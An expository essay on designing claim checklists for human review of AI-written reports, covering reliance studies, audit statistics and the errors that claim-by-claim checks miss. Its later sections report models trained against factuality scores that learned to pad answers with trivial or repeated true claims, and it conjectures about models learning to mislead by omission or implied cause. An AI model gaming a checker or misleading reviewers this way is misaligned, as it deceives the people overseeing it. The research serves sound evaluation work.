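The results of Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that showing the evidence and an argument for the verdict together is not a safe compromise. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with responses from an invented AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some responses contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

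| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came with no explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers.

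For someone who just wants answers from a good AI, the combination may still be best. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 74% of the questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. But a reviewer's job is to catch the 10% of answers that Theta would get wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, but they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources and ignored them. Some of that difference may reflect who chooses to open sources. Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which participants thought aloud. Those participants opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Reviewers may therefore use a checklist more in a demonstration with a researcher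 present than they will on their own.

Explanations did help people reject wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. One response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, so something else about those three questions may have contributed.

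This is a reason to keep figures and dates in a checklist's evidence column. A reviewer can spot the mistake at Harrow Lane from "Passed inspection, 11 March 2024" but not from "Confirmed by the inspection report". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research supporting this choice, which found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a line such as "2 × 300 = 600, more than 540" in a second, but checking a paragraph on why the pumps have enough capacity may take longer than doing the calculation.

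### More trust, less trust and the same edits

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a claim checklist, and with experts. In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. A chatbot answered questions about the papers. For one draft, its answers had ordinary links to source passages. For the other, the PaperTrail system split the answers into claims, matched them with claims and evidence in the papers, and listed relevant claims that the chatbot had left out.

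The researchers trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't edit the drafts noticeably more. On a scale where 1 means a person left the draft untouched, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the links, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers' confidence in the results didn't differ significantly either.

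Time pressure probably explains part of this. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and over half the participants complained about the limit. PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, and users rated it harder to use. One participant said they relied on the AI more because time was short. Another made no edits and spent the time questioning the chatbot.

PaperTrail's layout may also have mattered. It attached claims and evidence to the chatbot's answers, but the draft sat in a separate panel, so a researcher who found a weak claim had to work out which sentence of the draft it affected. A claim checklist avoids this step because its rows come from the text under review.

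The amount of editing is also a poor measure of checking. A reviewer may leave a paragraph alone after confirming that it is right, or seem independent of the AI after replacing a true sentence with a false one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues therefore showed that claim-level evidence made experts warier in this setting, but not whether the experts found more errors.

By contrast, trust rose in the cancer treatment trial by Adams and colleagues, in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings, or 21 each. The share expressing trust more than doubled when the AI's recommendations came as separate claims linked to treatment guidelines. That was an increase of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation. These results come from the trial's abstract, which gives no figures on whether clinicians caught wrong recommendations.

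Without such figures, the rise is hard to interpret. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right and a clinician trusts 66 of them. All 66 may be right, or she may have trusted 50 right ones and 16 that would harm patients. To measure checking, researchers have to count trust in right and wrong recommendations separately. A good display should raise trust in the right ones and lower trust in the wrong ones.

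Similar formats may have had opposite effects on trust because the evidence differed. PaperTrail showed gaps in answers that several researchers already considered poor, while the guideline links may mostly have supported the cancer advice. In that case, both groups reacted sensibly. Average trust is not enough to confirm this, and a designer who aimed for higher trust would have rejected PaperTrail because it made people cautious.

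### Judging before the verdict appears

Designers can also delay the verdict. A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such features reduce overreliance.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) first watched five students use a chatbot that displayed its evidence in tables. The researchers had set up the system to make errors. Students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for words that matched it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

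VArify first shows a summary of the evidence, and it shows the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm having reviewed the summary. When six food scientists tried the system, one looked through the evidence before ticking the box, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The study had no comparison group, and Lee and colleagues say it doesn't establish that VArify reduces overreliance. They also warn that users may become attached to the summary instead of the answer, because a model writes the summary.

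A reviewer can tick a box without forming an opinion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians had to form one, answering 16 dermatology questions each without help. For each question, they then saw an AI's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

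In 48 cases, the physician had committed to the right answer at the start and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did, even though they had looked at the evidence.

The numbers are small, and physicians who found the AI convincing may have judged its citations more generously. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show how much worse people would have done without first answering on their own. But it shows that giving reviewers evidence doesn't always stop them from accepting a wrong mark. A passage that appears to support a false claim can be more persuasive than the claim alone.

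Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also gave their own estimates before seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, and 38 of those switches were wrong. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Seeing the AI's view first is not always harmful. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion.

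Hiding the verdict altogether has drawbacks too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which removing an AI's direct answers reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In the animal experiment, the passages group caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers. For an engineer with 120 claims, every wrongly rejected claim means another call to a supplier or another search through the files.

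### Warning colours

Even doctors trained to use AI are vulnerable to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in which those who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a visible warning would help. The 72 doctors, who also had AI training, worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

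According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the color of the traffic light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here that marks can help professionals resist bad advice, but the interval includes a trivial benefit. The score also covered all of a doctor's reasoning, including alternative diagnoses and next steps, so it doesn't show how many errors doctors caught.

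The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The average also doesn't show what doctors do when a flawed recommendation gets a green light, the equivalent of a false claim marked verified.

Both parts of the warning would be easy to copy. A checklist could state at the top how often its verified claims have turned out to be false in past reports. It could also make the verified mark hard to earn, as the green light was, by using a stricter gate of the kind FactReview uses, though this would leave more claims unverified.

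### Arranging the checklist

The evidence for the main design choices is uneven:

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show passages without a verdict | Tested by Irons and colleagues on the public. People caught twice as many errors as with explanations written to justify the answer, and rejected more right answers. |
| Show the evidence before the verdict | Lee and colleagues tried it with six food scientists and no comparison group. |
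| Ask for a judgment before the verdict | Chanda and colleagues used it with every physician, so its effect is unknown. Persuasive citations still led physicians astray. |
| Colour the doubtful items | Tested by Qazi and colleagues on doctors, together with an accuracy figure. Reasoning scores rose. |
| Put disputed claims on top | None of these studies tested it. |
| Keep the original text one click away | None of these studies isolated it. Most of the participants of Kim and colleagues never opened a source. |

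Since so few people open links, each row should show the decisive passage between the claim and the mark. The engineer then reads "11 March 2024" before she sees the mark. She still needs links to the full source and to the original sentence in the report, because a passage can mislead out of context. One of the food scientists using VArify doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. In the source, researchers had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment.

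Listing disputed claims first makes sense for a reviewer who might run out of time. But it could also suggest that the rest are safe, and it separates steps from the argument they belong to. An engineer reading the generator's fuel calculation needs its five steps together, so the list should let her switch back to the order of the text.

Sorting by mark also conflicts with hiding the marks. If the disputed and unverified claims come first, the engineer knows that everything below them is verified, even when the marks are hidden. Hiding only the verified marks fails too, because an empty space then means "verified".

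The engineer could avoid this by working in two rounds. She first gets a short mixed list of the claims that matter most to her decision, in report order, with the marks hidden. For each claim, she reads the passage and records whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The checklist then reveals the marks, with her disagreements with the checker at the top and the remaining disputed claims below. Judging all 120 claims this way would take too long, but ten or fifteen might be manageable. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and the physicians' experience with citations suggests that she should go back to the full source before changing her answer.

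## Dividing an expert's time between flagged and verified claims

A reviewer who can't check everything has to divide her time between the claims the checker flagged and the ones it marked verified. Suppose the Harrow Lane engineer receives a report with 100 claims, 6 of them false, and needs two minutes to check each. The checker has a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 99%, as Vladika and colleagues found on their tumour board cases. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the checker either flags a claim or marks it verified, and that the engineer's checks are always right.

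On average, the checker flags 2.8 of the false claims (6 × 0.46) and 0.9 of the true ones (94 × 0.01). The table compares it with a checker whose sensitivity is 90%:

| | Flagged, 46% sensitivity | Verified, 46% sensitivity | Flagged, 90% sensitivity | Verified, 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3.7 | 96.3 | 6.3 | 93.7 |
| False claims among them | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Time to check them all | 7 minutes | 3 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |
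| Time per error found | 2.7 minutes | 59 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 5 hours 12 minutes |

With the weaker checker, the engineer finds errors 22 times as fast among the flagged claims as among the verified ones, so she should start with the flagged claims. But after seven minutes she has found fewer than half of the errors, and each further error takes about an hour to find. With the better checker, she finds nearly all of them in 13 minutes and has much less reason to keep checking.

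She can't tell from the list which checker she has. The better one would also flag 3.7 claims, on average, in a report with only 3 errors. Four flags could therefore mean that about three errors remain or that almost none do.

### How many verified claims are false

Let *p* be the share of all claims that are false, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. The share of verified claims that are false is

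*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*t*]

In the example, this is 0.0324 / 0.963, or 3.4%. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for any partial review, *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*), where *r* is the share of errors that the review covers and *b* is the share of items reviewed. The engineer can calculate *b* from the list, but she needs past audits to estimate *p* and *r*.

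With a specificity of 99%, the share of verified claims that are false is:

| False claims in the text | 46% sensitivity | 70% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% |

A verified mark from the same checker is therefore much less reliable on a careless text than on a careful one. When errors are rare, the share of verified claims that are wrong is close to *p*(1 − *s*), so halving the errors in the text helps about as much as halving the checker's misses. Specificity mainly affects the reviewer's workload. If it fell to 90% in the main example, the share would rise only from 3.4% to 3.7%, but the engineer would have 12 flags to check instead of 4.

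Some checkers also give each claim a score, so a reviewer can start with the verified claims that look most doubtful. Gulati and Wunder compared two such scores on maths answers from three open models. One was the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was right. The other came from a small program trained on the model's internal activity while it judged the answer. In all six tests, a reviewer with time to check 5% of the answers would find more of the errors using the trained score, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

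In one of those tests, the trained score found 9.3 points more of the errors, although the two scores didn't differ clearly on AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC gives equal weight to every review budget, even one that covers 80% of the answers, which few reviewers could manage. A buyer would learn more from the number of errors a score finds in the time available. The trained score also ranked answers less well when trained on a different set of problems, so a city would have to test it on its own reports.

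### Auditing verified claims at random

The engineer can check a random sample of the verified claims to estimate how many are false. If a share *q* of them is false, the chance that *n* random picks are all true is about (1 − *q*)^*n*. If all *n* picks are true, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *q* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects that no patient has yet had. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends that surgeons use a simpler limit of about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

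Checking 30 claims takes an hour. If none are false, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%, and if one is false, it is about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes ten hours, because the expert must check 300 claims and find none false.

The 3/*n* rule assumes a very large number of claims. With only 96 verified claims, an exact calculation shows that if 30 checks find no errors, up to 7 claims could still be false at the same confidence level. If 3 were false, as in the example, a random sample of 30 would miss them all 32% of the time.

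In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that a best guess at the rate should include what is already known about it. If hundreds of earlier checks put the rate at 3%, the engineer should expect slightly less than 3% after a clean sample of 30, not the 0% seen in the sample or the 10% upper limit.

A reviewer also learns less from a fixed number of checks when the text is longer. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) consider a text with two false claims and a reviewer who checks five claims at random. She misses both false claims 22% of the time if the text has 10 claims, and 88% of the time if it has 80. Suppose that half of all texts have no errors and the rest have two. If she finds no errors in five checks, the chance that the text has none rises from 50% to 82% for the short text, but only to 53% for the long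 one. To reach 80%, she must check 5 claims in the short text and 40 in the long one without finding an error. Bańka and Chudziak recommend checking more claims in longer texts or limiting the length of texts.

Checking a small sample can't show that a report is free of errors. The engineer would have to check 92 of 96 claims to be 95% sure of catching a single false one. Audits are more useful for measuring the checker's error rate over many reports. If the city checked 10 random verified claims in each of 30 reports and found no errors, it could put the upper limit on that rate at about 1% for reports of that kind.

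Such a limit holds only if the audit labels are correct and the selection rule was fixed before anyone saw them (*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, 2026). If the city tightens its gate because of errors found in an audit, it needs a new sample to measure the result.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in AI compilers, included an audit of this kind. Two people examined 600 of the records that an initial filter had excluded and found 4 that it should have kept, so the miss rate was at most 1.47%, with 95% confidence. Even a rate that low can matter when there are many records, since 1.47% of 20,000 excluded records would be 294 missed failures, more than the 264 the study confirmed among the records it kept.

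If the checker reports its confidence, the expert should sample claims at every confidence level, because checking only the doubtful ones would miss confident mistakes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sampled answers at random within each confidence level and weighted the results by the number of answers at that level. This recovered a model's true accuracy even though its confidence was poorly calibrated. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger levels got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 when every level got the same number.

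A city that reviews reports continually could also use audit results to adjust the confidence threshold for checking claims. The basic method in Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues' *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) checks every item below the threshold and a random share of the rest. It raises the threshold sharply when a random check finds an error, because similar errors have probably gone undetected, and lowers it slightly when an error is found below the threshold.

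Over a long stream, this keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target. But with random checks on 10% of the confident items, it takes more than 1,000 errors, or over 160 reports at six errors each, to guarantee that the share is within one percentage point of the target. The guarantee also assumes that the human auditor is always right.

### Ranking claims by what is at stake

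So far, an error in a date has counted as much as an error in a pump's capacity. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that time saved by checking less has to be weighed against the consequences of the errors that get through. In the main example, a two-minute check of a random verified claim has a 3.4% chance of finding an error. The check is worth doing if the error would take more than about an hour (2 / 0.034 minutes) to deal with later. With the better checker, the threshold is about five hours.

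The engineer can therefore rank claims by the chance of error times the harm if wrong:

| Claim | Mark | Chance that it is false | Cost if it is false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city took over the station in May 2009. | disputed | 75% | 1 hour of corrections | 0.75 hours |
| Each pump can move 300 litres a second. | verified | 3.4% | 1,000 hours of redesign | 34 hours |

The verified claim comes first. The costs are rough guesses, but she would have to be wrong by a factor of 45 to reverse the order.

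Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, multiply the chance of error by the harm and by a score for how easily a reviewer could fix the error, then divide by the time the review would take. They tested this formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone and by the full formula both selected almost only wrong answers. But the formula selected about 102 errors that the evidence could directly correct, compared with 43 for risk alone.

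The formula also left more severe errors unreviewed. In one run, it put every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence below the cutoff, because such errors are hard to correct. Park and colleagues assigned the harm and fixability scores by type of error and assumed every review took the same effort, so the test doesn't show how well reviewers could estimate harm, fixability or effort. An engineer who can reject a report should probably leave fixability out of the formula, since a serious error she can't fix is a good reason to send the report back.

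When an expert doesn't know how good the checker is, it is safer to assume that it is weak. In Lijo's model of checking, overestimating an AI's reliability tenfold can cause nearly five times as much loss as underestimating it tenfold. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short briefs containing nine figures each. The reviewer missed no wrong figures when told the drafter's true error rate, but when told a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment didn't include human reviewers.

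With one hour for the report, the engineer could spend 8 minutes checking the four flagged claims, 40 minutes on the 20 verified claims with the highest expected harm from an error, and 12 minutes on six verified claims chosen at random. She would learn little about this report from the six random checks, but they would add to the city's record of how often verified claims are false. The other 20 don't belong in that record because she didn't choose them at random.

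### When many claims are unverified

Real checklists also have unverified claims, and a strict gate can produce many of them. An expert would need an hour to review thirty at two minutes each, and probably longer, because the checker has already failed to find enough evidence in the available files.

Mei and colleagues watched 12 people read long AI answers and explain what they would do about doubtful passages. They mostly turned to a web search to check a name or a date. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they preferred to ask the model for a new version or a summary, compare the passage with another model's answer, or abandon it, and they rarely planned to check each claim. They also set aside doubts that mattered little or would take too long to settle.

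Asking the model for a new version makes sense only if it gets better sources, since otherwise the reviewer just has new claims to check. She can often save more time by grouping unverified claims by the evidence they need. If eight cost claims in the Harrow Lane report all depend on the price of a new pump, one call to a supplier may settle them. She can cut claims that don't affect her decision. If she can't find evidence in time for one that does, the report should state it as an assumption, or she should postpone approval.

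### Five checks to spend

Mei and colleagues tested whether the ranked list in U-Lens helps people make better use of a limited number of checks. U-Lens highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. The comparison system used the same scoring model but only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both systems, with a different AI-written text for each. They had to prepare the text for a teammate and had five verification credits. For each credit, they could open a Wikipedia page, ask one of two models, rely on their own knowledge or defer judgment. They then recorded a verdict. At the end, they wrote a note on what they had checked and what remained uncertain.

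| | U-Lens | Support labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Time to carry out and record one check | 2.7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of 5 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct verdicts on the checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 3.6 | 2.8 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct verdicts. U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they chose. It is therefore optimistic to assume that the engineer's two-minute checks are perfect, and a real reviewer would need more time or find fewer errors.

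The researchers had also left out nearly flawless texts, so almost every check could find an error. In a report with only six errors among 100 claims, more checks would find nothing wrong. On separate test texts, the scoring model ranked a random unsupported item above a random supported one only 73% of the time. Its priority score reflected only the estimated chance of error, so a doubtful birthplace could outrank a slightly less doubtful drug dose.

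Some participants read the unmarked text less carefully or skipped it. One said "there is no way I would verify" one of the sentences that U-Lens hadn't marked. When not in a hurry, another looked for problems that the system had missed. Mei and colleagues recommend letting users switch between focused checking and a review of the full text.

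## Errors that claim-by-claim checking misses

Even when every mark on a checklist is right, the text's conclusion can be wrong. Suppose the city asks an AI system whether Harrow Lane can take the rainwater from a new housing estate. The invented report reads:

> Harrow Lane's three pumps can each move 300 litres of water a second. The highest inflow on record is 540 litres a second, in the storm of November 2019. The new estate will add at most 90 litres a second in a storm like that. Together the pumps can move 900 litres a second, well above the combined inflow of 630. The city should approve the connection.

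The city has repaired pump 3, so all the factual claims are true and the checker marks them verified. The recommendation is still wrong. All three pumps empty into one pipe, which carries at most 560 litres a second, so another storm like the one in 2019 would flood the station. The report doesn't mention the pipe, so the checklist has no row for it.

### Omitted facts

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how little a missing fact affects claim scores. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions, then made two altered copies of each answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the shortened answer still described him as a respected warrior and spiritual figure but no longer named the Apache.

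For questions with a single correct answer, the average results were:

| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the sources support (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Most important claims that the sources support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Essential facts from the sources that the answer contains | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers that lack at least one essential fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

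Prioritizing important claims helped expose false claims but not missing ones, because a removed claim can't be counted. Only the measures that start from the sources responded to the omission, but they also flagged more than half of the original answers. Most reports are closer to answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a biography. On those requests, the measures flagged 87% of the original answers and 91% of the shortened ones, so a flag did little to show whether a claim was missing.

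Other researchers look for omissions directly. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, collected 15,000 political claims to study half-truths, which are correct statements that mislead by leaving out context. Their system infers what a claim is meant to make people believe, then estimates how much the missing context would change that belief. Adding the system to existing fact-checkers raised the F1 score for half-true claims by up to 16 points. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact before it assesses an article. A reviewer could add that fact to a checklist and check it like any other row.

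*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that even when open models had the full context, they often failed to compare a news preview with it and so missed misleading omissions.

### Misleading order and implied cause

True statements can also mislead through their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike is violent, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

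MontageLie is a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new account from the shuffled list, one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones.

Each summary had four false versions. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% in the hardest. Two people checked a sample of 200 false versions and found that, at every difficulty level, at least 96% changed the summary's meaning and at least 98% kept its events intact.

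The table gives the chance, in percent, that a scorer ranks a true summary above a false one. Guessing would score 50.

| Scorer | What it judges | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single facts | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Facts and the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

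FActScore did no better than chance. Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore as a remedy. It separates events from descriptive facts whose order doesn't matter, such as octopuses having three hearts. It checks each fact, then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source.

DoveScore is *α* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *α*) × *D*, where *α* is the share of all the facts that are events, *E* and *D* are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, and *O* is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If an account has eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, but half of the event pairs are reversed, its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, whereas its FActScore would be a perfect 1.

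DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points using the same model, but it beat a single request to judge the whole text by only one point. Neither DoveScore nor the single request is reliable enough for a reviewer. The models tested were weaker than today's best, which may do much better. The false accounts were also machine-written and based on fiction, so the results may not apply to technical reports.

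Strictly speaking, these accounts contain false claims about the order of events. A splitter that extracts only the events loses those claims, much as the splitters that Hu and colleagues examined lost causal links. A checklist could give such a claim its own row, for example "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John."

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies feeds of accurate posts that together lead a model to a false conclusion.

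### Claims that conflict only in combination

Suppose a report on Harrow Lane's wiring makes four claims: pumps 1 and 2 are on different circuits, pumps 2 and 3 are on different circuits, pumps 1 and 3 are on different circuits, and the station has two circuits. Any three of these claims can be true together, but all four cannot. At least one is false, yet the checker may have found a document supporting each one, perhaps because one wiring plan is out of date.

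*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair is compatible. It also describes a worst case, which one can picture as a ring of valves, each open or closed. Each claim states that a valve's position is either the same as the previous valve's or the opposite, and the last claim connects the last valve to the first. The claims are consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Switching any one claim between "same" and "opposite" therefore changes whether the set is consistent, and a reviewer who checks any smaller group of the claims will not find the conflict.

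### Answers to another question and lost conditions

An accurate report can answer the wrong question. If a city asks whether a pumping station can take more rainwater and receives 40 true claims about the pumps' history, every claim will pass the check even though none of them answers the question.

Splitting an output into claims can remove conditions as well as hedges. If a claim about the pumps' capacity loses the words "when the river is low", the flow tests still support it, but the engineer doesn't see the condition, which matters in a storm.

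*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) scores a list partly on whether its claims together imply the original text, which should expose a condition missing from the list. The scoring model was 99% accurate on test examples made the same way as its training data, but only 72% accurate on a standard collection of sentence pairs. A model trained on that collection was 94% accurate.

### Why safe and repeated claims score well

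The share of supported claims is easy to inflate. If sources support 8 of a report's 10 claims, it scores 80%. Adding ten truisms such as "Harrow Lane is a pumping station" raises the score to 90%. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises it to 100%, even if they covered what the engineer needed to know.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to score well on claim-by-claim checks by making obvious or repeated claims. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82% on biographies by writing obvious statements. Mistral 7B, a much more capable model, scored 54% on normal biographies and 78% after it was trained to repeat itself.

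The Core filter keeps only informative and distinct claims. It starts with statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A small model then estimates the probability *p* that a claim is true given such a statement, and the claim gets a weight of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a claim with a 95% probability weighs 0.05 and one with a 1% probability weighs 4.6. Core selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another.

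With the Core filter, GPT-2's score fell to 0.7% and the repetitive Mistral's fell to 22%, while normal Mistral biographies lost only about four points. Jiang and colleagues note that Core won't stop every way of inflating a score. It also can't restore a fact that the writer left out.

An informative claim may still be irrelevant. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had a model discard claims that didn't address the question. Among systems that gave long answers, discarding them lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied questions. Two people who audited the filter judged it correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A checklist should therefore collapse seemingly irrelevant rows and let the reviewer open them.

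In their results, the system with the highest share of supported claims in biographies made an average of only 0.6 claims per answer, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

### A writer trained against the checker

Developers who use claim scores as a training reward can accidentally teach a model these tricks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

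They compared several rewards. In the table, the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
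| Accuracy, relevance and a strong reward for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that the model with the highest share of supported claims gave the answers that GPT-4o ranked lowest. The model was adding true but less relevant general statements. Rewarding relevance largely solved the problem, but a strong reward for detail brought it back.

Earlier training for accuracy had mostly made answers shorter, but this accuracy reward probably encouraged padding. It was the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one, so an answer whose claims were all supported scored 1/2 with one claim and 50/51 with 50.

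Amatya and colleagues repeated the training on a smaller scale and found weaker evidence. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, but this shorter training doesn't seem to have produced more of this padding. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that produced long answers.

None of these experiments tested whether a model trained against a checker learns to mislead through omission or order, so the rest of this paragraph is conjecture. FActScore doesn't distinguish a true summary from a shuffled one, so on its own it wouldn't push a model towards shuffled accounts. But if the model were also rewarded when reviewers approved its reports, training could favour persuasion that the checklist doesn't cover, such as leaving out the pipe, implying a cause, or putting the argument into opinions and recommendations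 that the splitter skips.

Models can already do this, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the MontageLie accounts on request. Using one checker for training and another for review would help with one model's quirks, but not with omissions if both checkers look only at the claims in the text.

### Remedies and their costs

Before she reads the report on the new estate, the engineer could list what it must cover: the inflow, the pumps, the pipe beyond them, the power supply, and what happens if a pump fails. The report covers only the inflow and the pumps. Considering a pump failure would also reveal that two pumps can move only 600 litres a second, while the inflow could reach 630. If she read the report first, she might think only of the topics it covers.

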